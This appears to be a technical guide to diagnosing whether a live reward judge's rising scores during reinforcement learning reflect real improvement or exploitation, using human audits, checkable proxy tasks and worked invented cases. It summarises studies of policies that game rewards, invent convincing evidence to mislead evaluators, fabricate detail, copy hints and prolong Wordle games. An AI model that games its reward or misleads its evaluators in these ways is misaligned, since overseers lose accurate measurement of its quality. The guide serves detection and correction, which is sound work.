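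The figure of 47 outputs is an approximation, and an exact test needs a few more. These outputs should be a random sample of all disagreements. If the judges disagree on 29% of outputs, both need to score about 160 outputs to produce 47 disagreements. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more labels, about 194 to distinguish 60% from 50%.

Even a clear result from 47 labels leaves the size of the difference uncertain. If the live judge is right on 33 of them, or 70%, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. That is enough to favour the live judge, but not to determine precisely how much of the gap is real progress and how much is undeserved credit.

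The calculation also assumes that the developer checks the result only once. If the two judges are equally good, testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A sequential method such as Li's betting test avoids this. The developer keeps one stake for each judge, multiplies it by 1.4 when a label supports that judge and by 0.6 when it doesn't, and stops when either stake reaches 40. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. If the live judge is right 70% of the time, its stake reaches 40 after just under 50 labels on average, although an unlucky run takes much longer.

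### How much a judge can save

Judges can reduce the number of labels that an audit needs. One common method takes a judge's average score on thousands of outputs and corrects it by the judge's average error on a small labelled sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the best correction of this kind reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 means a quarter fewer labels.

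*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such methods can't save more than half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Suppose, for example, that 80% of a policy's outputs are good. A judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time but provides no information. An informative judge has to reject some outputs, but if its accuracy is at most 80%, it rejects at least one good output for every bad one. Even if it rejects every bad output, half of its rejections are mistakes. The correlation is then 0.61 and the saving is 37.5%. The saving approaches one half only as the policy becomes nearly perfect.

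This limit applies most directly when the policy has become more capable than the frozen judge. A developer who suspects improvement that the judge's scores don't reflect should therefore plan for nearly as many labels as an audit without a judge would need.

Another approach is to rearrange the earlier formula for a pass/fail judge's mean score, using labels to estimate the judge's error rates:

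true quality = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / discrimination

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimate of quality, and an extension lets them differ between groups of outputs, which is important during training. Suppose the live judge accepts 85% of new outputs, and that on old outputs it accepted 95% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. Using the old rates, the formula estimates true quality at 0.83. But if the judge now accepts 65% of bad outputs, true quality is 0.67. The error rates have to come from labels on current outputs, or the correction will hide the change the developer is looking for.

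### A blind audit of a trained policy

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions and then ran a small human audit. The training judge was a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small added classifier that predicted from the model's internal activations whether a response met each rubric item. The policy's rubric score, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 before training to 0.643 after.

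The audit used 100 questions that the team had reserved for evaluation. For each question, an annotator saw a reference answer, the titles of the rubric items, and one response from each policy in random order, without the models' names. The annotators preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the untrained one on 6. They called 13 ties and were unsure about 9.

Even if every tie and unsure case had gone to the untrained policy, the trained one would have won 72 to 28, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. But the annotators belonged to the research team and may have recognised the trained policy by its style, even without seeing its name. They also worked from the rubric titles, which could have led them to overlook faults that the rubric omits. The comparison shows that the policy improved, but not whether that improvement accounts for the whole rise in its rubric score.

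GPT-4o preferred the trained policy on 80 of the same questions. On the 72 where both the people and GPT-4o had a clear preference, they agreed 69 times. This is good support for GPT-4o's overall conclusion, but the starting policy was a base model with no instruction training, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. A live–frozen gap may depend on pairs that are much harder to judge. Developers could adapt this design by choosing pairs in which the live judge prefers the new output and the frozen judge does not.

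Xie and colleagues also give a reason to audit current outputs rather than rely on a judge's accuracy on stored ones. On stored science responses, a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the 1.7-billion one did, scoring 0.864 against 0.835. But it did worse as a training judge, and the policy trained against it reached only 0.506. In eight sampled groups of responses from late in that run, the larger judge gave every response almost the maximum score.

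### When wrong answers persuade people

The main objection to human audits is that a policy may learn to fool people as well as judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward that imitates human ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

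The evaluators had three minutes to assess an answer and ten to assess a program. They did not know whether a response came from before or after training. The table gives their false-positive rates on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
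| Questions, reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval of the policies rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while their correctness hardly changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result. The trained policy became better at supporting wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments, and its faulty programs could pass all of the few tests evaluators wrote.

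The finding is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that much of the evidence may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected these problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They still accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

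The critique weakens the evidence that ordinary training makes people this much easier to fool, although one failed replication doesn't show whether the other two experiments would replicate. Whether or not the critique is right, evaluators on the question-answering task accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers even before training, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three minutes was evidently too short to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and an audit at that speed would be of little use even with an honest policy.

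If training does raise people's false-positive rate, exploitation can look like improvement in an audit. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct both before and after training, and labellers accept 80% of correct answers throughout. If they accept 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, the policy's measured quality rises from 0.605 to 0.725 although its accuracy hasn't changed, and the live judge would appear to be right. Blinding the labellers doesn't prevent this, because the persuasion is in the answers they read.

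The best protection is to make labellers depend less on the policy's own argument. They can work out the answer first, consult a reference, run a full set of tests or look up the cited evidence. More time helps if they use it for such checks. For the question dataset used by Wen and colleagues, three to five people working without a time limit decided each correct answer.

Developers should also measure the labellers' errors. They can mix in outputs already graded against an answer key and count how many of the wrong ones the labellers accept. With 100 wrong outputs, the standard error of this acceptance rate is at most 5 percentage points. The wrong outputs should come from both the old and the new policy, because the warning sign is a higher acceptance rate for the new policy. If the rate does rise, the correction formula above also applies to human labels.

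### Checkable proxy tasks

The similar checkable tasks recommended earlier are useful proxies for open-ended work because answer keys cost less than human labelers and persuasive writing can't change the score. Xie and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, averaged over four runs with the options in different orders. This supports the view that the policy learned some science as well as how to satisfy a rubric. The evidence is modest because all four runs used the same questions, and multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the policy's explanations became clearer.

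A proxy task can also target a specific trick. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against fixed reward models built on either family. They then asked the policies ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. An honest policy should reply that it can't verify the nonexistent items. Another model labelled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

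| Policy | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

On questions about nonexistent things, the policies trained with the Llama reward model look much more honest. On ordinary questions, however, these policies had mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look things up. Neither reward model distinguished true answers from false ones, but the Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail and the Llama one to apparent diligence. A policy can thus score well on a single proxy task because of a new fault, so a developer who tests for invented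 facts should also test whether the policy still answers questions it can answer correctly.

The answer check has to cover the whole task. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests but measured correctness with an average of 34 tests, so a program could easily look right without being correct. The hidden answer key in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* did not have this weakness because each problem had one final answer.

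Even a close proxy covers only some of the skills that open-ended work needs. Better results on drug-dosage calculations are good evidence that the dosages in a policy's medical advice have improved, but weak evidence about its tone or its choice of what to mention. Building the check into the real task is safer, for example by asking for a full letter to a patient that must include a correctly calculated dose. Then it doesn't matter if the policy behaves differently on short test questions, though the check still covers only the dose.

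Developers can test a proxy task by collecting a modest number of human labels on open-ended outputs from several checkpoints and checking whether the proxy score and the labelled quality rise and fall together. They need to repeat the comparison occasionally, because a proxy that tracked quality early in a run may stop doing so once the policy finds a new way to exploit the judge. A flat proxy score is weak evidence of exploitation, because the policy may have improved at something the proxy doesn't measure.

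### Training on the audits

Developers with reliable labels may want to use them to train the policy or update the judge. This can work well, but the labels are then no longer a neutral measurement. Wang and colleagues studied this effect by auditing some responses during training. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average score from two larger reward models, which they call the gold reward.

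An unaudited response received the ordinary reward. An audited one received the gold reward instead, minus a fine if the ordinary reward exceeded the gold reward by more than a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues varied the probability of an audit and adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed constant. Because the gold reward was part of training, they used two other models as outside judges and measured how often the judges chose the trained policy's responses over those of the policy before reinforcement learning.

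Without audits, the trained policy won 66.6% of comparisons. Auditing 2% of responses with a large fine raised the win rate only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a small fine raised it to 71.4%. Rare large fines probably helped little because a few heavily fined responses dominated each update.

The 2% condition shows why training audits make poor measurements. Measured by the gold reward, the undeserved share of the policy's gain in ordinary reward fell from 41% to 20%. The outside judges' scores showed almost no improvement. Those judges were also language models and made errors of their own, but they had not influenced the training.

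In one condition, Wang and colleagues targeted audits at responses that the training reward model scored well above a second reward model, much as a developer might audit outputs with a large live–frozen gap. Per audit, this was no more effective than random selection. The share of responses that met this criterion grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Responses just below the audit threshold were also more common than under random audits, by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 7.6), but this is only weak evidence of evasion. If the effect is real, a policy trained with such audits could learn to keep the gap small, and a small gap would no longer be reassuring.

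Audits can be much more effective when their labels are exactly right. Moya and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

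They then audited accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less probable, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Although the audits fed into training, the results remain trustworthy because they took the final measurement by checking every digit on separate test prompts. The task was artificial, and the analysis behind the method assumes a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer. Human labels on essays would not provide exact correctness or a complete final check.

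Developers who want to train on audits should therefore split the prompts at random into two sets before anyone labels them. They can use labels from one set to update the policy and the live judge. They should use the other set only to measure true quality, and its labels should not influence either model or the choice of checkpoint. If different people label the measurement set, a policy that has learned the first group's blind spots is less likely to benefit from them in the final audit.

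## A worked diagnosis and what to do next

In this invented case, a live judge passes 850 of 1,000 new outputs and its frozen copy passes 620, the same gap of 0.23 as on the scoring grid. At the freeze, both judges passed 60% of the policy's outputs, and an audit also estimated true quality at 0.60. The developer now audits the new outputs, sampling each combination of verdicts separately. The table shows two possible results, which differ only in the quality of the outputs that only the live judge passes.

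| Verdicts | Outputs | Good, first case | Good, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 590 | 531 (90%) | 531 (90%) |
| Only the live judge passes | 260 | 78 (30%) | 221 (85%) |
| Only the frozen judge passes | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Both fail | 120 | 12 (10%) | 12 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 645 | 788 |

In the first case, true quality is 0.645. The live judge's mean score is 0.205 too high and the frozen judge's is 0.025 too low. Since the freeze, quality has risen by 0.045 and the live score by 0.25, so less than a fifth of the apparent gain is real.

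In the second case, true quality is 0.788. The live judge's score is 0.062 too high, and the frozen judge's is 0.168 too low. Quality has risen by 0.188, which is three quarters of the rise in the live score.

These estimates have sampling error. Suppose the developer labels 100, 100, 40 and 60 outputs in the four groups, and the starting estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.022. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from about −0.02 to 0.11 in the first case and from 0.13 to 0.25 in the second. So in the first case the policy may not have improved, but the live judge's scores are clearly too high.

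Some of the live judge's error may be general leniency rather than exploitation. If the judge now passes 70% of the old outputs, as on the grid, then general leniency accounts for 0.10 of its 0.205 error. The other 0.105 appears only on the new outputs and is worth investigating as possible exploitation.

### Restyling in the second case

The second audit shows that the frozen judge rejects many good outputs, but not why. The developer can take the 100 labelled outputs that only the live judge passed, of which 85 are good and 15 bad, and rewrite them in the old style. After confirming that the rewriting left their quality unchanged, the developer has the frozen judge score them again. It rejected all 100 before. Three possible results are:

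| Good outputs passed after rewriting | Bad outputs passed after rewriting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 85 | 3 of 15 | The frozen judge misread the new form |
| 9 of 85 | 2 of 15 | The frozen judge lacks the skill to recognise the improvement |
| 76 of 85 | 13 of 15 | The frozen judge over-credits the old style |

If the first result held for all 260 outputs, and the other verdicts stayed the same, the frozen score would rise from 0.62 to about 0.81, close to the true 0.788. The test needs the bad outputs because, without them, the third result would look like the first.

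### The order of checks

Human labels are the most expensive evidence, and many gaps can be explained without them. The table orders the checks roughly by cost.

| Check | What it takes | Result that permits stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Look for truncated inputs, unread scores and changed prompts | Existing logs | Correcting the records removes the gap |
| Score old outputs with both judges | A few thousand judge calls at most | The gap is as wide on old outputs as on new ones, so the live judge's scoring has shifted generally |
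| Read high-scoring outputs from before and after | A few hours | Most recent outputs contain an obvious trick, such as comments addressed to the judge |
| Remove suspected features and restyle outputs | A few hundred rewrites, each scored by both judges | Removing an empty feature lowers the live score and closes the extra gap |
| Test old and new policies on checkable tasks | New answers and a grading program | Accuracy hasn't risen, and the live judge accepts more of the current wrong answers than the frozen judge does |
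| Ask a third judge that uses a different procedure | More judge calls, possibly with tools | None, but its votes help choose what to label |
| Audit a weighted sample | Several hundred human labels | The interval is narrow enough to choose an action |

A general shift in the live judge's scoring explains the gap, but it doesn't show that the policy is sound, because an inherited weakness could be raising both scores. The early results in the table mostly reveal faults in the records or the live judge. To conclude early that the policy has improved, a developer needs correct answers to the training tasks or very similar ones.

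### Can logs replace the audit?

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports an attempt to determine whether records of one policy's games could show that a new policy was exploiting a flawed reward, or only that it had changed. The reward came from a fixed formula, so the experiment had neither a live nor a frozen judge.

In Wordle, a player has six turns to find a hidden word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The player here was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It chose from 156 words, few enough to calculate the exact probability of every guess. The main flawed reward valued yellow tiles above green ones, while the true score gave more credit for solving the word in fewer turns.

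The author used two tests. Before training, a reward counted as plausible only if a competent policy earned at least 1.5 times as much as a random player and the reward correlated at 0.30 or higher with the true score. After training, a policy counted as exploiting the reward only if its reward had risen and its true score had fallen relative to a common starting policy.

Seven reinforcement learning runs produced no exploiting policy. Some made the policy better at Wordle, because good play still earned nearly as much reward as the trick. The author then increased the reward for the trick by summing the reward over all turns, so that longer games earned more. One policy began to prolong its games, averaging six turns around the 80th of 100 training groups, but its average fell to 3.75 turns by the end. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't produce exploitation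 either.

The author therefore created exploiters by training the model to imitate a scripted player. One passed the second gate because its true score had fallen by 0.051, but two repeats of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result. The first comparison used different hidden words for different policies, which made it noisier. A developer should likewise repeat a borderline audit on the same prompts before discarding a policy.

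A later exploiter solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0%, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it often took longer. Labels that recorded only whether it solved the word would have shown an improvement.

To test the logs, the author recorded 2,000 games by a competent policy that chose a random word 15% of the time. Each game then received a weight w, the probability that the new policy would make the same guesses divided by the probability that the logging policy would. The first diagnostic was the effective sample size, here as a share of all the games:

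effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (2,000 × sum of w²)

The first diagnostic equals 1 if all games have the same weight, and is close to 0 if a few games carry nearly all the weight. The author decided in advance to treat estimates from the logs as unreliable if this value was below 0.05. The second diagnostic was the share of the new policy's guesses that the logging policy would make almost only through random exploration.

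| New policy | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but not exploiting it | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both reward and true score | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
| Exploiter whose certification the author withdrew | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three certified exploiters | 0.00 | 15–16% |

Effective sample size failed as a test for exploitation, because the much better player also fell below the threshold, while the policy that had become worse stayed above it. The share of unfamiliar guesses did better, and the author suggests using it to decide which policies to evaluate first. But 12% of the withdrawn exploiter's guesses were unfamiliar, even though its recipe hardly changed the true score in the repeats, so unfamiliar behaviour isn't necessarily worse.

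The author also compared one exploiter with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance, to check whether the diagnostics detected more than distance from the logging policy. To pass, a diagnostic had to correlate more strongly with the estimated difference between reward and true score than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six diagnostics passed. Effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

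The logs were still useful for estimating the flawed reward, and the estimates were accurate when the effective sample size was adequate. For example, the estimate for the worse policy was 0.365, and the policy scored 0.355 when it actually played. These estimates came from one small model, one logging policy and a single seed, and all the exploiters were artificial, so the experiment can't rule out better methods. It does give a reason not to infer exploitation from how far a policy has moved.

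### Choosing an action

The developer has to make separate decisions about the policy, the live judge and the frozen judge. The table applies once the artefact checks are complete.

| Finding | Policy | Live judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality has risen about as much as the live score, and restyling restores the frozen score | Continue | Keep | Convert outputs to a familiar form, or recalibrate |
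| Quality has risen about as much as the live score, but restyling doesn't help | Continue | Keep | Replace after an overlap period |
| Quality is roughly level and the live score is too high | Pause | Repair | Keep |
| Quality has clearly fallen | Roll back to the best audited checkpoint | Repair before restarting | Keep if it still detects the fall |
| Both scores are too high | Pause, or roll back if quality has fallen | Repair with new labels | Replace, because it has the same weakness |
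| The live score keeps rising on unchanged outputs whose quality is known | Pause if the drift changes which outputs win | Update less often, and correct it with labels | Keep |
| The audit can't distinguish a gain from a loss | Pause until more labels arrive | Make no further updates | Keep |

The advice to update less often rests on Sarr's experiment, which did not involve a language model.

In the first invented case, the developer should pause training and repair the live judge before it supplies more reward. The audit found no clear loss of quality, so returning to the starting policy isn't necessary. The developer could also audit an intermediate checkpoint. If its quality is 0.64 and it lacks the trick, going back to it would lose almost no quality, and training with the repaired judge wouldn't have to remove the trick.

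In the second case, training can continue, and the restyling result determines what to do with the frozen judge. The live judge's remaining error of 0.062 still deserves attention, because 98 of the outputs it passes are bad and could include early examples of a trick.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

A developer who mistakes improvement for exploitation loses time, and a rollback in the second case would also lose a gain of 0.188, though the developer can recover it if the checkpoints still exist. The opposite mistake is usually worse, because the policy keeps learning the exploit and the live judge may learn to reward it. Wang's fixed judges were rejecting far fewer wrong answers within a few dozen steps, so the exploitation can get worse while the developer waits for certainty.

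A simple calculation helps with the decision to pause. Let p be the probability of exploitation, d the cost of an unnecessary delay, and h the cost of continuing while the policy exploits the judge. Pausing is the better choice when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × d, or

p > d / (d + h)

If h is five times d, the developer should pause once the probability exceeds one in six. Rolling back needs stronger evidence than pausing, because an unnecessary rollback is worse than an unnecessary pause. For a policy that gives medical advice, h should include the harm bad advice could do if the policy were released. Delay may be the larger concern for a policy that writes limericks.

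The harm from wrongly replacing or keeping the frozen judge shows up later. Developers who replace a sound judge can lose the warning while the fault remains, and those who keep one that can't assess current outputs get repeated false alarms, which they may start to ignore.

### When task types disagree

The average can hide both a real gain and a real loss. Suppose half of the prompts in the first invented case are math problems and half are requests for personal advice, and quality started at 0.60 on both.

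| Task | True quality | Live score | Frozen score | Live judge's error | Frozen judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| Advice | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.62 | +0.33 | +0.07 |
| All | 0.645 | 0.85 | 0.62 | +0.205 | −0.025 |

The frozen judge looks nearly accurate overall only because its errors on the two tasks mostly cancel. The policy has improved at mathematics, but its advice has probably worsened. The developer could stop rewarding responses to the advice prompts until the live judge is repaired, and continue training on mathematics. Because both tasks use the same weights, further mathematics training could still change the advice, and the trick could spread to mathematical explanations. Regular audits of both tasks would show whether either happens.

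If the policy is mainly meant to give advice, rolling back may be worth the loss in mathematics. The developer should choose the task groups before looking at the results, since chance alone will often make at least one of 20 small groups seem to have declined. Each group also needs enough labels. Splitting 300 labels evenly between two tasks makes the standard error for each about 40% larger than for the whole sample.

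### Accepting a repair to the live judge

A repaired judge needs its own test before it supplies any reward, and a higher score doesn't show that the repair worked. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point about rubric updates in HarnessRL, a system that changes the rubric, the choice of training tasks and the guidance in the policy's prompts during a run. Making a rubric more lenient raises the reward even if the responses stay the same, whereas removing undeserved credit should lower it.

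*DecoEvo* (2026) improves the written instructions for a task solver and a rubric writer. It selects changes to the rubric writer's instructions by how they perform on separate audit objectives, and never counts the solver's total score in their favour. However, all the roles use the same frozen model, so the auditors may share the judge's blind spots.

HarnessRL applies the principle to criteria that reward something other than quality. It uses the same judge to score eight recorded responses to a task under the old and new rubrics, and accepts the new rubric only if it lowers their average score by 3.1 to 28.0 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues based the lower limit on the variation they saw when grading the same responses repeatedly, and the upper limit on the typical range of scores within a group. Each criterion that the update adds or rewrites must also distinguish between some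 of the eight responses. If no proposal passes after three rounds, the rubric stays as it was.

By contrast, a change to the policy's guidance must raise reward. To test this, the system generates new responses with the policy's weights frozen. A rise in their reward is informative because the rubric is the same before and after the change.

One randomly chosen task shows how misleading the reward can be when the rubric changes. Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward for answers about filter paper fell from 100.0 to 32.8. Over the same period, the average score from a stronger model that judged the answers without the rubric rose slightly, from 58.1 to 61.0. A developer looking only at the live score would have concluded that training had made the answers much worse.

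For the smaller of two policies, removing the component that tests proposed changes lowered the average on five outside benchmarks from 49.8 to 45.9. By the end of training without it, 14.1% of accepted rubric changes undid a recent one, compared with 1.6% in the full system. The component also tests changes to guidance and task choice, so these results don't isolate the effect of the rubric rule. Human annotators thought 82.5% of a sample of accepted rubric changes addressed the fault the system had diagnosed.

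In *EvoRS*, Li and colleagues require no fall in the score. They replay 12 groups of recent responses, chosen partly for low, high or widely varying scores and partly at random, under the current scoring system and each proposed one. A proposal has to meet five conditions:

- It runs without errors on every response.
- It creates no new critical fault, and none of six diagnostic measures, including calibration and hacking risk, falls by 0.05 or more.
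- The average of its diagnostics falls by no more than 0.15.
- Its scores remain spread out, with a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05 on the measure of how informative they are.
- If a model reviews the comparison, it gives the proposal at least 0.55 out of 1.

The system picks the qualifying proposal that best corrects the diagnosed fault while preserving the scores of unaffected responses. When Li and colleagues removed the option to reject every proposal, the final policy scored 1.8 points lower on roleplay and 0.2 lower on writing. They treat success on replayed responses as a reason to choose a scoring system, not as proof that the policy will improve.

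Neither set of rules requires human labels for each change, so a developer with audited outputs can apply a stricter test. In the first invented case, the live judge passes 609 good outputs and 241 bad ones. Suppose two proposed repairs each reduce that total from 850 to 700.

| Judge | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Mean error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current live judge | 609 of 645 | 241 of 355 | +0.205 | 0.27 |
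| First repair | 594 of 645 | 106 of 355 | +0.055 | 0.62 |
| Second repair | 502 of 645 | 198 of 355 | +0.055 | 0.22 |

Both repairs lower the score by 15 points and leave the same mean error, but the second is worse than the current judge at telling good outputs from bad. The developer should accept only the first, provided the labels used in this comparison were not also used to make that repair.
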